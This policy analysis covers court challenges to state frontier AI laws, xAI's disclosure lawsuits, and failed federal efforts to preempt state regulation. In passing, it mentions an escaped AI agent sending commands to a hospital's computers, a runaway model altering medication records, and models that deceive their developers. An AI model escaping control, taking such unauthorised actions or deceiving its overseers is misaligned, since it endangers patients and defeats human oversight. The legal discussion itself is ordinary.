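The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has not interpreted "uncontroversial" consistently. In 2019, it upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made shops warn customers that a phone carried in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines, because the warning did not force shops to take sides in a heated political dispute. The court later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so a developer would cite the later cases.

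Some judges would apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test only to required disclosures that correct misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold, of the research institute LawAI, call this a minority position. If courts adopted it, California could not rely on that test to defend most of SB 53.

### California's defeats over risk reports

In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked two California laws that made companies write reports. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law requiring social media companies to tell the attorney general how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories the state had chosen. The court decided that these reports were not commercial speech, because they made companies take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", so it applied strict scrutiny. It suggested the state could instead have required companies to disclose their terms of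 service and existing moderation policies. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce the disputed provisions.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law on children's online safety. Before offering a feature that children would probably use, a company had to write a report on whether the feature might expose them to harmful material, and plan how to reduce the risk. The court again applied strict scrutiny, because the law made companies give opinions about harmful content and, in effect, act as censors for the state. The attorney general could request the reports but had to keep them confidential. California argued that confidentiality weakened the free speech claim, but the court saw no reason why it would exempt a duty to write a report from the First Amendment.

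California can distinguish both cases, which were about online content, from SB 53, which is about physical danger. The Ninth Circuit's ruling of November 9, 2026, on two climate laws will be harder to distinguish. SB 261 would make companies with more than $500 million in revenue report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in revenue disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court held that California probably violates the First Amendment by requiring the risk reports and the disclosure of indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers. It let California enforce the rules on emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. Companies' first reports on those emissions were due the next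 day, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

According to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*, the judges had tried at a January hearing to distinguish standardized data from narrative that depends on a company's judgment. The outcome fits that distinction fairly well. A factory can meter the gas it burns, but estimating its suppliers' emissions requires many assumptions, and forecasting how drought will affect its profits in 2040 requires even more.

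The ruling on SB 261 is preliminary, but the law looks similar enough to SB 53 to raise concern. Both laws use a $500 million revenue threshold and require a company to publish its view of an uncertain future risk and explain how it is addressing that risk.

### xAI's suit over training data

The Ninth Circuit is also considering AB 2013, a disclosure law written specifically for AI. It requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to build any AI system they offer to Californians. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics, including who owns the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect.

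xAI argues that California is compelling it to speak about how it builds its model, Grok, and that the court should apply strict scrutiny. It also says that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets, since even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries help consumers choose between products. It calls them "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

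Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. He agreed with California that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare the models on the market. xAI had cited a legislative analysis to argue that the law was really meant to root out bias in training data. Bernal rejected that argument because the passage xAI cited came from a supporter's testimony and the law does not mention bias.

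But Bernal did not apply *Zauderer*, even though the summaries seemed factual, because the Supreme Court has used that test only for misleading advertising. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead, found it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The trade secret claim was weaker because xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains.

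The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That is a difficult question for a state with a growing list of disclosure laws. The court had not published a decision by November 28, so the law remains in force. Complying does not seem very burdensome. In its summary, OpenAI groups its data into a few broad sources and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI has posted a similarly general summary.

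A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the requirements to publish information in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would do them much less damage.

### Are code and model output speech?

Developers can make a separate argument against laws that control the model itself. They can claim that a model's code or output is speech, and that a rule about how the model must behave therefore restricts what its developer may say.

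Courts have partly accepted that code is speech. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new decision. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court for New York agreed that code is speech but noted that it also makes machines do things. The court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed.

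This reasoning is hard to apply to model weights, which are billions of numbers that people can't read the way they read source code, although researchers do learn from studying them. A developer that wanted to publish its weights would have a plausible speech claim, but a state could answer, as in *Corley*, that it was regulating what the weights let people do.

The law on AI output is less developed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, doubted whether this would hold if the company left the choices to AI. In 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide. In 2025, the judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's words were speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court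 decided the question.

The claim is much stronger when a person uses AI to say something. In 2024, Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, then challenged a California law against deceptive election content. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in 2025. The judge applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech by its content, and found that the state had less restrictive options, such as defamation suits. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required label would have filled Kohls's whole screen. The ruling protects a human satirist, so it offers much less support to a developer whose escaped agent sends commands to a hospital's computers.

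xAI has pressed the output argument in two newer suits. One is its April 2026 challenge to Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's claim that developing a model is an "expressive act", and that the law would force it to change Grok's training data and standing instructions to match the state's views on fairness and race.

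No court appears to have ruled on that claim. xAI, Colorado and the federal government, which had joined the suit on xAI's side, asked for a pause. Bloomberg Government reported that the resulting order protects companies from penalties until two weeks after the court decides on a new request from xAI for an injunction. Colorado has since replaced the law with a narrower one due to take effect in January 2027. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October.

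The other suit concerns Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. The ban carries penalties of up to $500,000. xAI asked for an emergency order three days before the ban took effect in August. A district judge refused because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's signing and had not shown irreparable harm. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not assess whether xAI's speech claim was likely to succeed.

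On October 2, a federal appeals court put the ban on hold while xAI appeals (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026), so it is very weak evidence about whether AI output is speech. But it does show that a developer can stop a state AI law, at least temporarily, even when the law passed with almost no opposition.

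### Four duties, from publishing to shutting down

No developer appears to have brought a free speech challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. If one did, the duty to publish a safety framework would be the most vulnerable. The duties to follow the framework and to report incidents confidentially would be much easier to defend. Whether a shutdown order survived would depend on the state's reason for it.

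**Publishing a framework.** Some parts of a framework are close to plain fact, such as who approves a release, while others involve judgment, such as how the company decides that a model has become dangerous. The judgments are the most useful part to officials, but requiring companies to publish them is also the hardest to defend after the climate ruling.

How closely a document relates to a product also matters. A transparency report comes out with a new model and describes its intended uses, so a court could treat it as information for customers, as Bernal did with training data. A framework's section on internal use concerns models that nobody can buy yet. If a court found that section noncommercial and applied strict scrutiny, California could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. But the developer would reply that the state could get the same information without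 making the company publish it.

California's best answer is that SB 53 does not require companies to express a particular view. A company that thinks the danger is remote can write that in its framework. In *X Corp.*, the court also seemed willing to accept a duty to disclose existing policies, and SB 53 resembles that duty, at least for companies that already had frameworks.

Requiring a company to follow its published framework mostly regulates conduct. If a company promises to test each model for dangerous biological knowledge and doesn't, the state penalizes it for skipping the test, not for its opinions. The Federal Trade Commission has long acted on much the same principle against companies that break their published privacy promises. But this duty depends on the duty to publish. If a court struck down the publishing requirement, a company could stop writing a framework, and the state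 would have nothing to enforce.

A developer may also promise in its framework that a model will refuse certain questions. It could argue that the state is regulating its model's output, but this argument is weak while the company chooses its own safeguards. The argument would be stronger if the state listed subjects that every model had to refuse to discuss.

Governments routinely collect confidential facts from companies, including in tax returns and bank examinations. Developers likewise report incidents to Cal OES in confidence, on a brief form that mostly requires facts. Explaining why an event qualifies takes some judgment, but only about a specific event that has already happened.

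Under *NetChoice*, California can't rely on confidentiality alone. This matters more for the summaries of risk from internal use. They are confidential, but they contain the company's assessment of a danger, much like the reports the court blocked in that case. California also lost a case over confidential filings in 2021, when the Supreme Court struck down its demand for charities' donor lists. That decision rested on donors' freedom of association, which a developer reporting a runaway model could not easily invoke.

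**Obeying a shutdown order.** California officials have proposed a power to order emergency shutdowns, which none of the three laws creates. Two Supreme Court cases suggest how judges might treat it. In 1986, the Court let New York close a bookstore where prostitution was taking place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. In January 2025, it upheld a federal law that would ban TikTok, despite the app's 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted that the government was worried about China collecting Americans' data, not about what people said on the app.

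By that reasoning, an order to switch off the model that was changing medication records in Fresno should survive a First Amendment challenge, because the state would be stopping a break-in and the copy in Virginia has no audience. An order to withdraw a public chatbot for giving offensive political answers would almost certainly fail. Cases between these two are harder. If a state shut down a model with 100 million users because one version could help make a pathogen, users could claim a right to receive information, and a judge would ask why the state had not ordered a fix or restricted only the dangerous version.

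### How vulnerable are the frontier laws?

The laws may be vulnerable for reasons beyond the climate ruling. SB 53 requires companies to discuss "catastrophic risk" as the state defines it, and a developer that considers such risks science fiction could object to writing about them at all. SB 53's main purpose is also public safety, not helping shoppers compare products, so Bernal's reasoning about training data may not apply to it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, treats xAI's complaint as a preview of constitutional arguments in later cases.

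Defenders reply that these are ordinary disclosure laws for a new product. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* argues that courts have consistently rejected similar challenges, because people should have basic information about products that can affect millions of lives. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* page, which introduces the free speech group's brief in the case, adds that a few companies control nearly all the information about their systems, and that disclosure lets people make informed decisions as citizens as well as consumers. That is a good argument for the value of disclosure, but it could hurt California's case, because a document looks less like commercial speech when it serves citizens more than customers.

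Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that the courts would probably favor the state. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation called xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low". Both support AI regulation, and both spoke before the climate ruling. There now seems to be a substantial chance that a court would block some of the risk assessments SB 53 requires developers to publish, even if xAI loses its own case.

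A Ninth Circuit ruling against AI disclosure requirements might not affect New York or Illinois, because it would not bind federal courts there. In 2009, the federal appeals court that covers New York used *Zauderer* to uphold a rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts. If appeals courts disagreed about AI disclosures, the Supreme Court would be more likely to take a case.

### Writing laws with a lawsuit in mind

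Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, connect disclosures to products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A cautious drafter might replace a requirement to "summarize your assessment of catastrophic risk" with a requirement to list the tests a company ran, their dates and scores, and how many hours outside evaluators had with the model. Officials might find the list easier to check, but a company could complete it accurately without mentioning that its own safety team considered the model dangerous, unless the law required it to disclose that too.

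Legislators also have to be careful about what they say. If a law's sponsor announces that it will shame reckless companies, the companies' lawyers can use that statement to challenge the law. xAI used an official bill analysis as evidence of California's motives, and a court might have given more weight to similar words from a legislator.

The risk of a lawsuit also gives states a reason to move information from public documents into confidential ones, as California did with internal-use assessments, although lawmakers may have had other motives for that change. Confidential reports burden speech less, but outsiders can't check them. A state could also set safety requirements directly, for example by requiring developers to store weights on isolated computers. Such a rule would raise few speech problems, but the state would need more technical staff, and the rule might be easier to challenge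 for regulating conduct in other states.

Even a state that eventually wins can lose a lot of time. The climate suit began in 2024, and the courts have so far decided only whether to block the laws temporarily. xAI's training data suit has taken eleven months to reach the same stage. A two-year pause would outlast several generations of models. Rashkovich warns that repeated requests for injunctions could make AI laws pause and restart unpredictably while models become more capable.

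A badly drafted law can also make better ones harder to defend. California wrote its social media law to learn how companies handled hate speech and misinformation. It lost *X Corp.* over that law and now has to defend its AI laws in the same court.

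## What came of the attempts to stop states from regulating AI?

Lawsuits challenge state AI laws one at a time, but Congress could block all of those laws at once. Republican leaders tried to do that twice in 2025 and failed. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, and the Justice Department has since taken positions in two lawsuits, neither of them about a frontier AI law. As of December 2026, the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place.

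### Ceilings, floors and moratoriums

A federal *ceiling* and a federal *floor* both set a national rule, but a ceiling forbids states from demanding more and a floor lets them. A *bare moratorium* forbids state rules for a number of years without replacing them with a federal rule.

From January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If Congress acted, the effect on that deadline would depend on the approach it chose. The first two rows of the table assume a federal deadline of 15 days.

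| Approach | Federal deadline | New York's 72-hour deadline | What New York would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 15 days | Displaced | Nothing, unless the federal law shared the reports |
| Floor | 15 days | Still in force | A report within 72 hours |
| Bare moratorium | None | Unenforceable until the moratorium ended | Only what companies volunteered |

A moratorium could reduce oversight more than a ceiling while it lasts, even though the state law stays on the books and takes effect again later. During a moratorium, a developer might not have to report an incident to anyone, whereas a ceiling at least requires a report to the federal government.

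### The ten-year moratorium in the House

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the budget bill that carried much of Trump's agenda. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill by one vote.

No state had a frontier AI law yet, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills. Legislatures could still have passed them, but attorneys general could not have enforced them until 2035. The text exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws with criminal penalties. These exceptions would not have helped SB 53 or the RAISE Act much, because both single out AI developers and impose only civil penalties. A state might have been able to keep its incident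 reporting rule enforceable by making a missed deadline a crime.

Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would burden startups and slow American companies in competing with China. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, traces the idea to large AI companies and their trade associations, which had asked the White House for preemption and then lobbied for the moratorium. Alvarez works at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, but concedes that smaller firms' worries about compliance costs may have some basis. The industry was also divided, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument."

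Many Republicans in state government also opposed the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop it. More than 30 California legislators from both parties did the same, warning that it threatened public safety and state sovereignty, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the budget bill, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

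The wording would also have been hard for courts to apply. Alvarez argues that the definitions were broad enough to cover almost any computational tool, and that judges would have struggled to separate laws that restrict AI from laws that facilitate it. SB 53 does both, since it requires incident reporting and provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. California could presumably have gone ahead with the cluster while leaving the reporting rules unenforced.

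### Broadband money in the Senate

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Every provision in such a bill has to be mainly about federal spending or revenue. A ban on state AI laws is not, so Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband networks. His version also dropped the exception for criminal laws. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, raised concerns, Cruz rewrote the text to tie the moratorium more closely to the broadband money.

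The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz presented the moratorium as a condition on $500 million in new funding, which a state could decline. Alvarez argued that the wording probably applied to the whole $42.5 billion broadband program. The difference mattered for a state like California, which had been promised about $1.86 billion from the program, or 4.4% of the total. The same share of $500 million is about $22 million, which California could easily have given up to enforce a frontier law. Giving up $1.86 billion would have been much harder, especially for rural counties waiting for a connection.

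On June 29, Cruz and Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws that protect children or a person's voice and likeness, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn cared about likeness because Tennessee has a law against AI imitations of musicians. The compromise had no exception for catastrophic risk, so a state that took the money could not have enforced a frontier law until 2030.

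The deal lasted about a day. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had already asked Congress to remove the moratorium. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal, saying that until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy, "we can’t block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and even Cruz voted against it. Alvarez warns against reading the vote as near-unanimous support for state AI laws, and blames the moratorium's defeat on its drafting and on the reconciliation rules. That seems right, because once the compromise had collapsed, senators who liked the idea had little to gain by voting for a moratorium that was going to fail.

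### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump publicly supported the idea. SB 53 was due to take effect in January, and a ban like the one proposed that summer would have blocked it before then. Leaders never published a text, so it is unclear what exceptions they would have made.

The objections were much the same as in the summer. A November letter from the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, called it irresponsible to bar states from acting when there were no meaningful federal protections. In December, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2025) noted that Republican governors had also urged Congress to protect state laws. A defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters had to win over Democrats. House leaders gave up the attempt in early December.

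### The executive order

Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that gave five jobs to federal agencies:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful output, and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment.
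- States with laws on the list would lose access to part of their broadband money, and other agencies would look for grants that they could withhold.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful output.

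The order also directed White House officials to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws. The bill was supposed to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but the order named no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

The FCC's task bears most directly on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both are mainly about reporting and disclosure. The FTC's task hardly affects them, because neither law regulates what a developer's models output.

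None of this displaced any state law. The Supremacy Clause puts the Constitution, treaties and federal laws above state law, but an executive order is an instruction to the president's own agencies. The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply with an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the Court sided with Texas because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president that power.

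A federal agency's regulation can override state law only if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. No statute clearly gives the FCC authority over the safety of AI models. In 2019, a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to block all state net neutrality laws because the agency could not point to a statute that let it do so. An FCC standard for AI incident reports would probably meet the same objection.

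The funding threat has a similar weakness. Congress decides what states must do to receive federal money, and agencies can't freely add their own conditions. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit ruled against an earlier Trump order that would have withheld grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers. But a threat can influence a legislature even if a court would eventually reject it, because the state may have to wait years for the money.

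The agencies were also slow. Commerce's list was due on March 11, 2026, but the department still had not released it when the law firm Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* after April 24. The delay held up other parts of the order, because the FCC's deadline ran from the list's publication.

### The Justice Department's two cases

The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law in Colorado. Two weeks after xAI sued over the state's AI discrimination law in April 2026, the department asked to join the suit on xAI's side, and the judge agreed the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The department objected that the law banned some discrimination by algorithms but exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination.

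The case then stalled because the court paused enforcement and Colorado replaced the law. In July, a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

It is unclear whether the Colorado case belongs to the task force. Jenner & Block points out that the department's announcement did not mention the task force, although the intervention could well have resulted from Trump's order.

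The second case is xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. In August, the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government comment on a lawsuit without joining it. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department cited the December order in the filing. The department argued that Minnesota's definition of intimate images is broader than the federal one and would cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The appeals court gave no reasons when it put the ban on hold in October, so it is unclear whether the federal filing helped.

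The Justice Department does not appear to have filed its own suit against any state AI law, or to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The frontier laws are harder to challenge than Colorado's. A 1964 civil rights law lets the US attorney general join private lawsuits about racial and other discrimination, but SB 53 has nothing to do with discrimination. A Commerce Clause challenge would be difficult after the Supreme Court's pork ruling. The First Amendment argument is probably the most promising, especially since the Ninth Circuit's November decision on climate reports, but a developer is better placed to make it than the federal government because the developer is the one being made to speak.

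The department announced a different AI task force in November 2026. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### The June draft

In March 2026, the White House published the legislative framework the order had called for. In it, the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome and to keep states from regulating how companies develop models. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempted state laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, partly because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

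Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, came out in June. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use a model after its release, and general laws such as product liability would still have applied. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* concludes that the clause would have affected the three frontier laws most. It adds that many other state laws cover both development and use, so courts would have had to decide which parts survived. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

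Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have set federal standards that states could not exceed, and it offered a lot in return. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the three state laws by turning their main requirements into national standards, which state attorneys general could enforce alongside the federal government. Attorneys general could also choose to receive all the confidential information companies submitted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have run the system with an authorized budget of $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now, and could have paid experts more than the normal federal scale allows. A private verifier would have checked every large developer twice a year and, unlike Illinois's auditors, would have had to judge whether the company's precautions were adequate.

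States would have both gained and lost under the draft's rule on incident reports. New York and Illinois would have lost their 72-hour deadlines, because the federal deadline was 15 days unless someone was in imminent danger. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of an incident did not require actual harm. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, which Cal OES considered outside SB 53. California's attorney general could have read that report by opting in. However, the draft left out SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers.

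So states could have learned more about some incidents under this ceiling than they do under their own laws. The main drawback would have come later, when states wanted to change the rules. Under the draft, California's November proposal for mandatory testing during training would have had to wait until about 2029, unless Congress adopted it first. Trahan's office defended the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to keep working on the issue.

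### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. They narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks that the bill addressed, which left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had criticized the June draft, then endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the change did little to protect SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because those laws cover catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte still presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

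Many state officials supported federal regulation. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). A state can support federal minimum standards for the same reasons it passes its own law, and such standards leave it free to set stricter rules.

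Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take over in January. By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act again, and two other bills had joined it. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills, find that none would preempt stronger state laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The election and the summer's incidents probably both contributed to that shift.

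| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal requirements before release | No binding safety standards | Federal approval | Government safety standards |
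| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. Until then, state laws would remain the main source of reporting duties. If a federal ceiling on state regulation had the same delay but displaced state laws on the day it passed, developers would have 18 months with neither federal nor state rules.

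Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Maloy's support matters beyond her one vote because it shows that a Republican can oppose federal limits on state regulation for an ordinary conservative reason, that states should govern themselves.

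A federal floor would protect some state powers better than others. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can coexist with a slower federal one, since a company that reports within three days satisfies both. But if a federal regulator approved a model under the MONITOR Act and California then ordered its developer to shut it down, the developer would argue that California was obstructing a federal decision. A clause preserving state law might not defeat that argument. In 2000, the Supreme Court held that a federal car safety standard overrode a state-law claim that a car should have had an airbag, even though Congress had included a clause preserving such claims.

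None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Each would need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, then Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Democrats will therefore need Republican support, and some Republicans may ask for preemption in return, so the ceiling could easily come back.

### Did the threat change what states passed?

The threat seems to have had little effect on the big frontier laws. New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, while the moratorium was still pending in the Senate. The same month, Michigan Republican legislator Sarah Lightner introduced a frontier bill that would require yearly outside audits. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports that state senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 within about a week of the 99–1 vote, and that state legislators thought they had a window to act. Governor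 Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's executive order. Illinois then went further than California by requiring audits.

SB 53 ended up much weaker than SB 1047, and Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 explains this better than anything that happened in Congress. The late cuts to SB 53's penalties and audits came in September 2025, two months after the moratorium had failed.

New York's amendments, which brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53 three months after the order, are harder to interpret. Developers had lobbied for changes like these and would have wanted them even without a federal threat, but the threat gave states another reason to copy each other. Phillips-Robins and Singer had predicted that very different state laws would create the patchwork that the moratorium's supporters feared, while similar laws could become the basis for a national standard. The June draft borrowed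 heavily from all three state laws, which suggests that they were right about the national standard. Illinois even included a provision in SB 315 for its possible replacement by federal law.

Federal pressure probably mattered more elsewhere. Colorado replaced its discrimination law within weeks of the Justice Department's intervention, although its legislature had already delayed the law once and its governor had doubted it since signing it in 2024. The clearest case is Utah, where the White House told state senators in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican legislator's bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The bill did not pass. A Republican state has more reason than California to worry about displeasing a Republican White House and is less likely to be sued over it, so a phone call or a memo may accomplish more there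 than the task force has in court. The effect on these states is easy to underestimate because bills that legislators decided not to introduce leave no record.

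## How many AI laws are states passing, and do they fragment oversight?

Federal pressure has not stopped states from passing AI laws. They enacted 109 in the first half of 2026, compared with 121 in the first half of 2025, though the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Hardly any of these laws concern frontier developers, and the three main ones that do are very similar, despite President Trump's complaint of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (S&P Global, 2025).

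### Counting bills and laws

MultiState, a lobbying firm that tracks legislation, found fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, and its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) had already counted 1,561 by March 2026. The 2026 figure may include some older bills, because most states have two-year sessions and a bill that stalls in the first year can often return in the second. States enacted 99 AI laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, by MultiState's count. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses its own method, counted 49 enacted in 2023.

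Other trackers reached very different totals for 2025, mainly because they counted different things. CAID, a group at the University of Denver, counts "core" bills whose main subject is AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only measures likely to create direct compliance duties for private companies. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association of legislatures, uses a much broader definition. NCSL's bill total comes from Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025), and an NCSL official gave the rough number of laws in a talk reported by PYMNTS (2025). Cutoff dates also affect the totals. Transparency Coalition (2025) stopped counting in late October, and MultiState's total rose by eight laws between late November and the end of the year.

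| Tracker | AI bills in 2025 | AI laws in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 |
| NCSL | 1,033 | About 100 |
| New York University (Brennen) | Not given | 159 |
| CAID | 657 | Not given |
| Transparency Coalition | Nearly 600 | 73 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 |

The lowest count is the most relevant to the patchwork argument, because laws that set up study groups or govern how state agencies buy software require little of private developers.

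### What the laws cover

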